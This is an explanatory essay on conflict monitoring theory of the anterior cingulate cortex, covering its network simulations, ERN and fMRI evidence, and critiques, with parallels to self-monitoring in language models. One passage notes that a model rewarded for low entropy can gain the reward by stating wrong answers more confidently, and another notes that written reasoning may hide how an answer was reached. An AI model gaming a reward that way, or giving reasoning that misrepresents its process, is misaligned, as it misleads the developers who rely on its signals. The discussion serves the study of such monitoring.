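# Conflict monitoring theory, its critics, and the design of AI self-monitoring

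## What would it take for a brain or a machine to monitor itself?

Conflict monitoring theory, from cognitive neuroscience, tries to explain how people detect that a task needs more of their attention. It concerns the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that becomes active when people face competing responses, make mistakes or work hard. Neuroscientists have disputed for more than two decades what that activity signals. The dispute also bears on artificial intelligence, because a language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and a developer who wants it to catch its own mistakes has to decide what it should measure about its own processing.

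The theory was a response to a gap in older work on cognitive control, the processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal despite habit or distraction. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, objected that most theories described what control does once it is active but not how the brain detects that control is needed. This left control as "a sort of homunculus that 'just knows' when to intercede", a little person in the head whose judgement is itself unexplained. Their account pairs a regulative part, which influences processing, with an evaluative part, which supplies the regulative part with information about how processing is going. The evaluative part computes a quantity called a monitoring signal, and much of the argument since 2001 has been about which quantity that is.

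### Two laboratory tasks

In the Stroop task, a participant sees a colour word and has to name the colour of the ink. On an incongruent trial, the word RED might appear in green ink. The right answer is "green", but reading is so automatic that "red" starts to form as well, and people respond more slowly than they do to RED in red ink or to a row of coloured Xs.

In the Eriksen flanker task, the participant presses one key if the middle letter of a row is H and another if it is S. The row HHH is easy. SHS is harder because the correct key is H but the outer letters match the S key. Yeung and Summerfield report in *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012) that error rates on such rows can exceed 20 per cent under modest time pressure. People usually know at once when they have pressed the wrong key.

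Behaviour in these tasks shows that people adjust control as they go. Botvinick and colleagues point out that Stroop interference is greatest on the first one or two trials of a block, which suggests that attempting the task recruits control. Interference is also smaller when incongruent trials are frequent. After an error in a speeded task, people slow down and become more accurate. With long practice, some tasks become automatic and people withdraw control. A complete theory has to explain what triggers each of these changes.

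### The anterior cingulate and the methods for studying it

The ACC lies just above the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, and curves around its front end. Most of the debate concerns the upper part, the dorsal ACC. *Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Heilbronner and Hayden, 2016) describes its connections with brain systems for emotion, executive control and movement, and each set has inspired its own theories. Many anatomists call most of the same territory the midcingulate cortex, so papers that use different names may describe the same tissue.

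Three accounts of the ACC dominate the debate. According to conflict monitoring theory, the ACC detects when incompatible responses are active at the same time. In the predicted response-outcome (PRO) model, it predicts the outcome of an action and signals when that outcome fails to occur. According to the expected value of control (EVC) theory, it estimates how much control is worth the effort.

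Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates brain activity well but measures it indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that lag seconds behind the activity of neurons. Researchers typically subtract activity on congruent trials from activity on incongruent ones. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) notes that this kind of subtraction isolates a mental process only if the two conditions differ in that process alone. Incongruent trials also take longer and demand more attention, so the extra activity might reflect either.

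Electrodes on the scalp can time brain activity to the millisecond but locate it poorly. They revealed the error-related negativity (ERN), a voltage change that starts at about the time the muscles begin a wrong response and peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds later. Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, explain that different arrangements of sources inside the head can produce identical voltages on the scalp, so the voltages alone cannot identify the source. In 1994 a single source in the cingulate fitted the ERN, and Yeung and Summerfield still named the ACC as the source in 2012. But in recordings from inside the brains of people who pressed a wrong button, the error signal peaked after about 100 milliseconds in the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies higher on the same inner surface, and after about 130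 milliseconds in the cingulate. Fu and colleagues conclude that both areas generate the ERN, so the scalp signal does not measure the ACC alone.

Single-neuron recordings are the most direct evidence. Researchers make them routinely in macaques, but in people only when surgeons need electrodes in the brain anyway, for instance to find the source of epileptic seizures. Patients' medical needs therefore determine who takes part and where the electrodes go. In both species, some neurons fire more after errors than after correct responses, before any outside feedback arrives. This shows that information about the error is present in the region, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. The location of the monkey recordings is also a problem, because most come from the upper bank of the cingulate sulcus, and Heilbronner and Hayden report that anatomists disagree about whether that strip is cingulate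 cortex.

Lesion studies come closest to testing causes. If damage to a region impairs an ability, the region probably contributed to it, though researchers rarely know how well the patient performed beforehand, and the brain reorganises after an injury. Preserved performance is harder to interpret. Genon and colleagues stress that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour, a principle called degeneracy, so a patient who still does well may be relying on a different system. A deficit alone also does not show which part of self-monitoring has failed, because a patient who no longer detects errors may look as careless as one who detects them but cannot adjust.

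### Monitoring, control and three separate jobs

The standard vocabulary for that distinction comes from memory research. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided a cognitive system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta level starts, changes or stops what the object level is doing. They compared the two flows to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Speaking yields no information about the other end of the line, so a system that only controls can't tell what its object level is doing. A system can also monitor without controlling, and their example is a time traveller who can watch history but isn't allowed to affect it.

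Monitoring can be badly wrong and still steer behaviour. In an earlier experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but then recalled 49 per cent. People may judge their learning by what is still in short-term memory, which predicts recall a moment later but is a poor guide to recall in an exam. In Nelson and Narens's preliminary results, people predicted their later recall more accurately if they waited briefly before judging.

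Nelson and Narens's downward flow combines two jobs, choosing a response to a problem and carrying it out. Detecting the problem is a separate job that comes first. In the row SHS, detection means registering that both keys are becoming active. The choice might be between waiting longer and attending more narrowly to the middle letter. Carrying out the second option means changing how strongly the outer letters drive the response. In an AI system, a monitor might flag an answer as doubtful, a rule might choose between searching for a source and asking the user, and other software would run the search. A system can fail at any one of these jobs while the other two work.

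It is hard to locate the failure from behaviour alone. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) applied the Nelson and Narens scheme to 20 language models, most of them since superseded. After each answer, the model had to keep or withdraw it. The main score, the withdraw delta, is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, withdrew between 91 and 99 per cent of its answers on the five main tasks, although it scored 100 per cent on four of them. Cacioli considers the behaviour of the five models that kept nearly everything consistent with monitoring without control, but it is just as consistent with no monitoring, since a model that never detected its errors would also keep every answer.

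### What a language model offers a monitor

Developers can examine the process that produces a language model's behaviour. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Given "The capital of Australia is", it might assign 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.2 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to "Melbourne". The software usually picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process.

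Entropy summarises how evenly the probability is spread. For probabilities *p*, it is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

measured in bits. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the alternatives become more equal. The Canberra example gives about 1.16 bits. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be about 0.16.

High entropy does not always mean uncertainty about the facts, because the probability may only be split between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It is Canberra". A developer can avoid this problem by asking the model the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree in substance, which takes roughly ten times as much computation.

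Two further sources lie inside the process that leads to the answer. Hidden activations are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute between input and output. A developer with access to the model can record all of them on every run, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The developer can then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer is wrong. Written reasoning is the text that many current models produce before they answer. It is easy to read, but it is itself output, and it may leave out how the model reached its answer. Nelson and Narens took a similar view of people's reports about their own minds. They treated introspection as an instrument with distortions to measure, much as an optics researcher studies a telescope.

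### Calibration and discrimination

A developer can judge any of these signals by its calibration and its discrimination. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-monitoring in language models, distinguishes the two. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination, which the survey calls metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

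The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen error a higher alarm than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For an alarm with only two settings, such as keep or withdraw, AUROC equals (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is Cacioli's withdraw delta written as a fraction. A model that keeps everything has a Δ of zero and scores 0.5.

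A signal can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time and attaches 70 per cent confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the confidence is useless for finding errors. Suppose another model attaches 99 per cent confidence to every right answer and 98 per cent to every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, but its AUROC is 1.0. The second model is much easier to fix, because a developer can rescale its confidence against past results. Rescaling can't help the first model separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer would still have the same confidence.

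### Four requirements for a monitoring signal

A useful signal has to arrive in time. Fu and colleagues distinguish conflict that arises while a person is still choosing, when control can change the response, from conflict that arises after the response and can serve only to evaluate it. The ERN peaks too late to prevent the error that evokes it, but early enough to help with the next trial. Different kinds of monitoring run at different speeds. Yeung and Summerfield report that people can start to correct a wrong key press within 10 to 20 milliseconds but take much longer to signal the error deliberately, and that in some eye-movement tasks participants corrected all of their errors but noticed only half. How early a signal must arrive depends on the action. A model can rewrite a bad paragraph, but an AI agent may be unable to recall a payment it has sent.

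A monitor also has to distinguish errors from correct responses. An alarm that sounded on every SHS row would catch many mistakes, but if 20 per cent of responses to those rows were wrong, four in five alarms would be false. Such an alarm tracks difficulty, which is related to error but not the same.

The signal should also indicate what to do. A single number can show that something is wrong without showing what. High entropy in a language model might come from a missing fact, which calls for a search, from an ambiguous question, which calls for asking the user, or from a choice between two good wordings, which needs no action. If the signal does not distinguish these cases, some other part of the system has to choose the response, and that part is again an unexplained homunculus.

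Finally, the signal has to keep working in new conditions and under training. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry, ease of processing often goes with being right, but people reasoning in a hurry overlook relevant parts of the problem, and the ease of their answers gives them a false sense of being correct. Language models are uneven in a similar way. In Cacioli's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdraw delta was 8 percentage points on a learning task (an AUROC of about 0.54) and 93 on a task about magnitudes (about 0.97). Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the gap may be noise. Still, a developer who had tried only the magnitudes task would have trusted a signal that was barely better than chance on the learning task.

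Training raises a different difficulty because it changes the system being monitored, as practice does in people. When participants had to think of a verb for each noun on a list, their ACC was active at first, but the activity faded after they had rehearsed the list several times. It returned with a new list. Botvinick and colleagues take this as support for their theory, since a well-rehearsed answer no longer has competing answers. In a machine, the signal could fade without the answers improving. If developers reward a model for low entropy, it can earn the reward by giving the same wrong answers with more confidence, and they would discover this only by comparing the signal with actual errors again.

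## How does conflict monitoring work?

Conflict monitoring theory is both a claim about the brain and a set of computer simulations, which give its central terms exact meanings. Botvinick and colleagues took small, previously published neural networks that were built to explain how people perform laboratory tasks, and added to each one a unit that measures conflict. The unit only measured conflict in the first set of simulations, but in the second set its measurements also adjusted the strength of the network's focus on its task.

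### The network

The Stroop network consists of units whose activation rises and falls over short time steps called cycles. A unit raises the activation of other units through positive connections and lowers it through negative ones. Input units represent the word and the ink colour. Response units represent the possible answers, such as "red" and "green", and each suppresses the others through negative connections as it becomes active. Two task units, one for naming colours and one for reading words, provide control. When the colour-naming unit is active, the ink colour has more influence on the response.

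On a trial where the word RED appears in green ink, the simulation first activates the colour-naming unit and suppresses the response units so that the network can't answer early. It then switches on the inputs for the word and the ink colour. The word activates the "red" response and the ink activates the "green" one. The word pathway is stronger, as in a practised reader, but the colour-naming unit adds activation to the ink pathway. The network, like a person, answers slowly because both responses are active and inhibit each other until one wins.

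The added unit measures conflict between the response units on every cycle. Its readings were higher on incongruent trials than on congruent or neutral ones, which matches the brain scans. Conflict on incongruent trials also peaked higher when the colour-naming unit was weaker. In this network, conflict signals that control is too weak for the task, and a system could use it to determine when to strengthen control.

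Botvinick and colleagues applied the same measure to tasks with several acceptable answers. When they gave a word-reading network the letters FI followed by two blanks, the units for FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE all became active. Conflict rose much higher and lasted longer than when the network received a whole word. The same reasoning applies to verb generation, in which people think of a verb for each noun. Barch and others found more ACC activity when people answered "bell" with a weakly associated verb such as "hear" than with an obvious one such as "ring". This result fits the theory, but weakly associated verbs are presumably also harder to find.

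The researchers did not change the published networks' settings in these first simulations, so they could not have tuned the networks to match the scans. However, they chose networks built on the same assumption they made, that many processes run in parallel and interfere with one another.

### Measuring conflict

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had set out in 1957 and 1960 what a measure of conflict should do. It should rise with the activation of the competing responses and with the number of them, and it should be greatest when they are equally active. Berlyne's own measure was entropy multiplied by average activation. Botvinick and colleagues preferred one that did not require them to turn activations into probabilities. They borrowed it from John Hopfield, who had defined the "energy" of a neural network in 1982:

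*E* = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

Here *a* is a unit's activation, *w* is the strength of the connection between two units, and the sum covers every pair of response units. Connections between competing responses are negative, so the minus sign makes the result positive.

With only two response units, the formula is simple. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, used a connection strength of −3. The sum counts the pair once in each direction, so the energy is six times the product of the two activations. The table below omits the six because it doesn't affect comparisons. The entropy column treats each activation's share of the total as a probability.

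| First response | Second response | Conflict (product) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The product of the two activations meets Berlyne's criteria. Halving both activations from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the conflict to a quarter. Entropy stays at one bit because it depends only on their proportions, so Berlyne had to multiply it by activation. Adding a third response at 0.5 to the original two would create three competing pairs instead of one and raise the conflict from 0.25 to 0.75. For a given total activation, the product is greatest when the two responses are equal.

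Conflict is zero when one response has an activation of 0.95 and the other has an activation of 0, whether the winning response is right or wrong. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so this kind of monitor can work without access to it, which makes it useful. But the monitor can't detect a mistake unless another response is competing with the wrong one.

### From conflict to control

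Conflict had triggered control in earlier systems, such as the problem-solving program Soar, but mostly as a background assumption. In their second set of simulations, Botvinick and colleagues used it to reproduce detailed measurements of human behaviour. The amount of control on the next trial depends on the control and the conflict on this one:

*C*(*t* + 1) = λ*C*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(α*E*(*t*) + β)

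*C*(*t*) is the control on trial *t*, and *E*(*t*) is the conflict on that trial, usually added up over all the trial's cycles. The constant α converts conflict into units of control, and β is the level at which control would settle if there were no conflict. λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of control that carries over from one trial to the next, so control changes slowly when λ is high.

In the flanker network, control is attention to the middle letter. Three attention units, one for each letter position, receive inputs that always add up to 3. The middle unit receives *C*, and each outer unit receives half of the remainder. At *C* = 1 attention is spread evenly, and at *C* = 3 it is all on the middle letter. For this task α is 4.41, β is 1.08 and λ is 0.5, so each trial moves control halfway towards α*E* + β.

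The table follows control over four trials. The conflict values are invented, and the rest follows from the equation.

| Trial | Control, *C* | Input to each outer position | Conflict, *E* | α*E* + β | Control on next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, incongruent | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 1.85 |
| 2, incongruent | 1.85 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| 3, congruent | 1.91 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
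| 4, congruent | 1.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

The first incongruent trial shifts attention towards the middle letter, so the second causes less conflict and control hardly rises any further. Control then gradually falls over two easy trials. The equation describes how control falls as well as how it rises, and no part of the system has to judge how hard the task is.

Botvinick and colleagues reproduced three effects in this way. One was conflict adaptation in the flanker task, which Gratton, Coles and Donchin had reported in 1992. After an incongruent trial, people respond faster to another incongruent row but more slowly to a congruent one. The simulation did the same because narrower attention reduces the influence of the outer letters, which slow responses to incongruent rows and speed responses to congruent ones.

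The second effect concerned how often incongruent trials occur in the Stroop task. Tzelgov, Henik and Berger compared blocks in which 12.5, 25 or 37.5 per cent of trials were incongruent. Interference shrank as the proportion rose, while the advantage of congruent words over neutral ones did not change reliably. In the simulation, frequent conflict kept the colour-naming unit strongly active, and the simulated results followed the same pattern.

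The third was the change in behaviour after errors. In experiments that Laming published in 1968, people judged which of two standard lines they were seeing. After a mistake they became slower and more accurate, then returned to normal over the next few trials. To simulate this, the researchers made control regulate caution instead of attention. Before each stimulus, a priming unit brings both responses closer to the threshold for answering, which makes the network faster but more prone to error. The researchers gave α a negative value, so that conflict reduces the priming. With the same settings, the simulation also reproduced Laming's finding that response times on neighbouring trials are similar, and an earlier finding by Gehring and others that people slow down more after errors with a larger ERN.

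One mechanism thus accounts for three different effects, but the researchers had more freedom here than in the first set of simulations. They used a λ of 0.5 for the flanker task, 0.95 for the Stroop task and 0.75 for Laming's task. A trial's influence halves with each later trial when λ is 0.5, but takes about 14 trials to halve when λ is 0.95. Botvinick and colleagues report that the general pattern of results did not depend on the exact values, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of fitting.

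The researchers also decided in advance what control would do in each task. They built the network so that conflict made it attend to the middle letter, favour the ink colour or wait longer, depending on the task. They assumed that in people the task instructions settle this before the first trial. Conflict then determines how strongly control acts but not what it acts on, so the theory removes only part of the homunculus. The signal could carry more information if the brain had a separate detector for each pair of incompatible responses, because the detectors would show which responses were competing. A single measure of the total inhibition among responses would show only that there was conflict somewhere. Botvinick and colleagues found no data that could decide between these possibilities.

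### Why errors produce conflict

If an unopposed mistake produces no conflict, it is not obvious why the ACC should respond to errors. Yeung and colleagues attribute the ACC's response to what happens just after the key press.

Suppose the row is SHS, so the correct key is H. The simulation adds random noise to every unit, and on some trials the noise and the two outer letters push the S response over the threshold before the network has properly processed the middle letter. The network continues processing the row after this error. As the middle letter comes to dominate, the H response becomes active while the S response is still active too. If S is at 0.6 when H reaches 0.4, the conflict is 0.24. Then H suppresses S and the conflict disappears. In the simulation, the difference in conflict between errors and correct responses peaked five cycles after the response, which corresponds to 80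 milliseconds. According to the theory, this burst of conflict appears on the scalp as the ERN.

The same process explains how people can correct a mistake almost immediately. If the late activation carries H over the threshold, the network also makes the correct response. It did so after 63 per cent of its errors, without first detecting them.

On correct trials, by contrast, any conflict comes before the response, and further processing only strengthens the response already made. This answers the early criticism that correct responses to SHS involve conflict, yet no ERN follows them.

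The simulation also accounted for a finding that had looked like evidence against the theory. In 2000, Scheffers and Coles found a larger ERN after errors on HHH than after errors on SHS, even though SHS has more conflict. In the simulation, all three letters of HHH support the correct response, so that response becomes active faster after a mistake and competes more strongly with the one just made.

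Other researchers had attributed changes in the ERN to how much people care about their errors or expect them. For instance, Gehring and others had suggested that the ERN is larger when experimenters ask for accuracy instead of speed because errors then matter more to the participant. Yeung and colleagues explained the increase by attention instead. A person trying to be accurate focuses more on the middle letter, so the correct response becomes active sooner after an error.

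Holroyd and Coles tested the role of expectation in an experiment where one letter was the target on 80 per cent of trials. People made errors nearly 70 per cent of the time when the rare letter appeared in the middle of common ones, but less than 5 per cent of the time when the common letter appeared in the middle of rare ones. The ERN was small in the first case and large in the second. Holroyd and Coles concluded that the ERN signals that an outcome was worse than expected. Yeung and colleagues reproduced this difference in ERN size with a network that makes no predictions, by making it more responsive to the common letter and the common key. They chose the size of this bias to match people's error rates, not the ERN. Because both explanations can account for the result, the experiment can't show which is right.

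A new experiment gave the theory a better test. If conflict on correct trials comes before the response, it should produce a voltage change then, from a brain source similar to that of the error-related negativity (ERN). Yeung and colleagues proposed that this change was the N2, a negative voltage that emerges about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. They recorded from 64 electrodes while 16 students each completed 816 flanker trials with arrows instead of letters. Correct responses took 421 milliseconds on average for incongruent rows and 352 for congruent ones, with error rates of 18.7 and 2.1 per cent. The difference in the N2 between the two kinds of row peaked 88 milliseconds before the response, and the ERN peaked 56 milliseconds after it.

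The two peaks were 144 milliseconds apart. The simulated peaks were nine cycles apart, which also comes to 144 milliseconds, although the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit this experiment. Students with a larger ERN also tended to show a larger N2 difference (a correlation of 0.60). However, the real ERN was about twice as large as the N2 difference, which the model did not reproduce, and the model's signals lasted too long. The estimated sources of the two voltages were 1.1 centimetres apart, which is within the usual variation for this method but does not establish that the sources are the same.

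Yeung and colleagues then asked whether the conflict after a response could reveal errors. They tested a simple detector that signals an error whenever this conflict exceeds a threshold. In a simulation of careful responding, with 90 errors and 910 correct responses, the detector with one threshold caught 75 per cent of the errors and gave false alarms on only 4.5 per cent of the correct responses. But because correct responses were so much more common, even that low rate produced 41 false alarms alongside 68 true ones, so only 62 per cent of the alarms were right.

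The false alarms came from conflict left over from before the response. The detector performed far better when it started measuring only after this conflict had faded. At its best, it caught 95 per cent of the errors in the careful condition, and fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms were false. People in similar experiments detect 80 to 95 per cent of their errors, and 7 to 9 per cent of their alarms are false.

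The detector works because the simulated errors are hasty, and further processing tends to correct them. If someone had misremembered which key went with H, more processing would only strengthen the wrong response, and there would be no late conflict to detect. The theory also has trouble explaining why a voltage change much like the ERN appears when an experimenter tells people they were wrong, since no second response need be active at that moment. In a later review, *Conflict monitoring and anterior cingulate cortex* (2004), the theory's proponents acknowledged that findings about errors posed specific challenges to it.

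### The imaging experiments

According to the theory, the ACC responds to errors and to difficult correct trials for the same reason, so both responses should appear in the same place. Carter, Braver and colleagues tested this with fMRI in *Anterior Cingulate Cortex, Error Detection, and the Online Monitoring of Performance* (1998). Participants watched a series of letters and pressed one key for an X that followed an A, and another key for everything else. Because 70 per cent of the pairs were A then X, participants were tempted to press the first key when a pair began with A or ended with X, but not both. The ACC was more active on both kinds of trial, and the same area was also more active on errors.

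This result fits conflict monitoring, but it does not show whether the ACC detects conflict or resolves it. Many researchers at the time held that the ACC exerts control itself, by selecting which objects should guide action. Both views imply that the ACC should be active on incongruent trials. Separating them requires some trials with strong control but low conflict, and others with weak control but high conflict.

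Botvinick, Nystrom and colleagues (1999), in *Conflict Monitoring versus Selection-for-Action in Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, used conflict adaptation to separate conflict from control. Participants did a flanker task with arrows during fMRI, and the analysis compared incongruent trials that followed another incongruent trial with those that followed a congruent one. The stimuli and correct responses were of the same kind in both cases. After an incongruent trial, attention is already narrow, so control is strong and conflict is low. After a congruent trial, attention is looser, so control is weaker and conflict is higher. If the ACC exerted control, it should have been more active after an incongruent trial. Instead, it was more active after a congruent one, when conflict was higher.

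Botvinick and colleagues (2001) describe a companion study by Carter and others (2000) that used the Stroop task. Half of the blocks contained many incongruent trials and half contained few. People responded faster to incongruent words when these were frequent, which shows that they were concentrating more on the ink colour. The ACC's response to an incongruent word peaked higher when such words were rare, so it was again most active when control was weakest.

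A defender of the older view could reply that the ACC makes a last-moment effort on the trials where control was too weak to begin with. Botvinick and colleagues concede that fMRI data can't rule this out, because the signal is too slow to distinguish detecting conflict from responding quickly to it. They object that the brain would then need two control systems, one that prepares for difficulty and one that acts only at the last moment, and they knew of no independent evidence for the second.

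Both studies concern the first half of the loop, from conflict to the ACC. In 2001, the evidence for the second half, from the ACC to control, was indirect. Critics also doubted that conflict adaptation was real. In a task with few stimuli, an incongruent trial often exactly repeats the previous one, so people may respond faster only because they have just seen the same stimulus and made the same response.

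Kerns and colleagues (2004), in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, addressed both problems in an fMRI study of the Stroop task. They controlled for the effects of repetition and still found the adjustment. Greater ACC activity on a conflict trial predicted a larger adjustment in behaviour afterwards. It also predicted greater subsequent activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, which the theory treats as the source of control. This is the sequence to expect if the ACC detects conflict and the prefrontal cortex responds to it.

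The sequence does not prove that the first event causes the second. A lapse of attention, for example, could raise activity in the ACC and then prompt a recovery through some other mechanism. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, note that the evidence for the region's role in conflict still consists largely of correlations from brain imaging. Botvinick and colleagues proposed more direct tests in 2001. They predicted that damage to the ACC would reduce both conflict adaptation and slowing after errors, and that electrically stimulating its conflict-sensitive cells would make behaviour more focused and more cautious.

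## Does the evidence show that the anterior cingulate monitors conflict?

Imaging studies of conflict monitoring mostly compare brain activity on incongruent and congruent trials, and behavioural studies compare performance after each kind of trial. Critics have proposed simpler explanations for both differences. Recordings from single neurons and studies of brain damage avoid some of these problems, but their results are inconsistent.

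### Time on task

People take longer to respond on incongruent trials. Beldzik and Ullsperger (2024), in *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects*, measured average times of 641 milliseconds for correct congruent responses and 728 for correct incongruent ones, a difference of 14 per cent. fMRI is too slow to separate strong activity from long activity, so a region that was equally active throughout every trial would produce a larger signal on the longer trials. The visual cortex also produces a larger signal when a person looks at a flashing checkerboard for longer, which is not taken as evidence that it detects conflict.

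In 2011, Jack Grinband and others argued that the same effect explains the ACC's response to incongruent trials. They scanned people during a Stroop task and selected trials by response time. When the congruent and incongruent trials took equally long on average, activity in the region was the same for both. Slow congruent trials, in which the word and the ink colour agreed, produced more activity than fast incongruent ones. They concluded that the activity follows time on task and not conflict.

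Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick replied that this argument assumes more conflict on every incongruent trial than on every congruent one, which their theory does not. The theory defines conflict by the responses that become active in the brain, not by the stimulus. Random noise can activate the wrong response to RED in red ink, which competes with the right one and slows it. On an incongruent trial, a participant who is concentrating hard may hardly process the word. The theory therefore predicts more activity on the slow congruent trials, as Grinband's group had found. Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick also objected that the group's simulations differed substantially from the published model, and that time on task does not identify any mental process that would link response times to brain activity.

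Joshua Brown, who was developing a rival theory, replied separately in *Medial prefrontal cortex activity correlates with time-on-task* (2011), which considered what the correlation implies for theories of control. He and William Alexander published the PRO model in the same year. According to *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict* (Beldzik, Domagalik and colleagues, 2015), the time-on-task result helped lead researchers from conflict monitoring towards a theory of predicted outcomes.

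Grinband's group answered both replies in *Conflict, error likelihood, and RT* (2011). They argued that Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick's defence makes the idea of conflict too broad, an objection Beldzik and Ullsperger share. If conflict is "any sensorimotor or cognitive process that lengthens RT" (response time), researchers can no longer distinguish it from a lapse of memory or attention.

The dispute also shows why matching response times can't settle the question. Kim, Carp and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task*, explain that if response time measures conflict better than trial type does, slow trials should produce more activity than fast trials of the same type, and congruent and incongruent trials that take equally long should produce equal activity. The time-on-task account makes the same two predictions. Kim and colleagues found that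 the difference in activity between trial types vanished in healthy young people once they controlled for response time, but both accounts can explain that result.

A better test needs a task in which response times vary but only one response is possible. Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, scanned 24 adults during a task of this kind and an interference task. Activity rose with response time in both, and the increase in the single-response task was large enough to account for the whole difference between congruent and incongruent trials in the interference task. A defender of conflict monitoring could argue that pressing the key competes with waiting, but then almost any delay would count as conflict. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter*, a 2009 analysis of several fMRI studies, also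 found greater activity on slower trials in frontal and parietal areas and in the thalamus, so the relationship isn't specific to the ACC.

Other results are harder to explain by response time alone. Beldzik and colleagues closely followed Grinband's methods in a task where people responded with eye movements. After the researchers controlled for response time, every region that responded to conflict, including the pre-supplementary motor area, was still more active on incongruent trials.

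Beldzik and Ullsperger then tested 35 people on the Stroop and Simon tasks. In their Simon task, participants pressed a key to report the colour of a dot, and an incongruent dot appeared on the opposite side from the correct hand. They selected trials so that the average response times were almost identical, at 673.6 and 673.8 milliseconds. The difference between congruent and incongruent trials disappeared at the peak of the signal in the midcingulate cortex, which is roughly the dorsal ACC. It remained in a network that included the pre-supplementary motor area, where it was present among fast trials as well as slow ones. If fast incongruent trials involve little conflict, as the reply to Grinband suggests, it is unclear why this network should respond more strongly to them. Conflict monitoring theory may describe a real signal but assign it to the wrong brain region.

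However, the midcingulate result depends on the analysis. In a second analysis, Beldzik and Ullsperger kept all the correct trials and included response time as one predictor among several. When half of the trials in a block were incongruent, the midcingulate response was still 0.09 standard deviations higher to an incongruent trial than to a congruent one. When only a fifth were incongruent, this difference shrank to about 0.01, although interference in people's response times grew from 65 to 101 milliseconds. Conflict monitoring theory predicts a larger difference when incongruent trials are rare, since they should then cause the most conflict, and Carter and others had found this with the Stroop task in 2000. The difference shrank because congruent trials evoked more midcingulate activity in the blocks where they were frequent. Beldzik and Ullsperger suggest that the midcingulate anticipates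 when the next incongruent trial will come, so a congruent trial is a surprise when people expect an incongruent one.

They also report that only the pre-supplementary network showed conflict adaptation. Its extra response to incongruent trials fell by 0.09 standard deviations after another incongruent trial, while the midcingulate's fell by 0.06. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so the figures do not show that the two areas differ.

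The effect of practice is hard to explain whether the ACC tracks conflict or response time. Erickson et al. (2004) found that Stroop interference was as large in the second half of a session as in the first, but the ACC's response to it faded. Under either account, the ACC should have kept responding. The length of a language model's written reasoning is ambiguous in the same way, because it may reflect uncertainty or just a longer problem.

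### Repetition and learned associations

Schmidt (2019) points out that most of the proposed evidence for conflict monitoring comes from two behavioural effects, conflict adaptation and the smaller interference in blocks where incongruent trials are frequent. If people's memories for particular stimuli can produce both effects, neither is evidence that the brain detects conflict.

Repetition is the simpler problem. The table lists what can carry over from one trial to the next in a Stroop task that uses only red and green.

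| Previous trial | If the next trial is congruent | If the next trial is incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent (RED in red) | Word and colour both repeat, or both change | Only one of them repeats |
| Incongruent (RED in green) | Only one of them repeats | Word and colour both repeat, or both change |

People respond quickly when the whole stimulus repeats, but slowly when only one feature repeats, because that feature reminds them of their previous response, which may now be wrong. This increases interference after a congruent trial by making congruent trials faster and incongruent ones slower, and it reduces interference after an incongruent trial by doing the opposite. The resulting pattern looks the same as conflict adaptation but doesn't require any change in attention.

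Mayr, Awh and Laurey tested this explanation in 2003 with a flanker task that used arrows. They found conflict adaptation only when the same stimulus appeared twice in a row. In a second experiment, they alternated horizontal and vertical arrows so that no stimulus could repeat on the next trial, and the effect vanished. Botvinick and colleagues had used a similar arrow task in their 1999 imaging study, which found less ACC activity on an incongruent trial that followed another incongruent trial. Some of that reduction may therefore have come from repeated stimuli.

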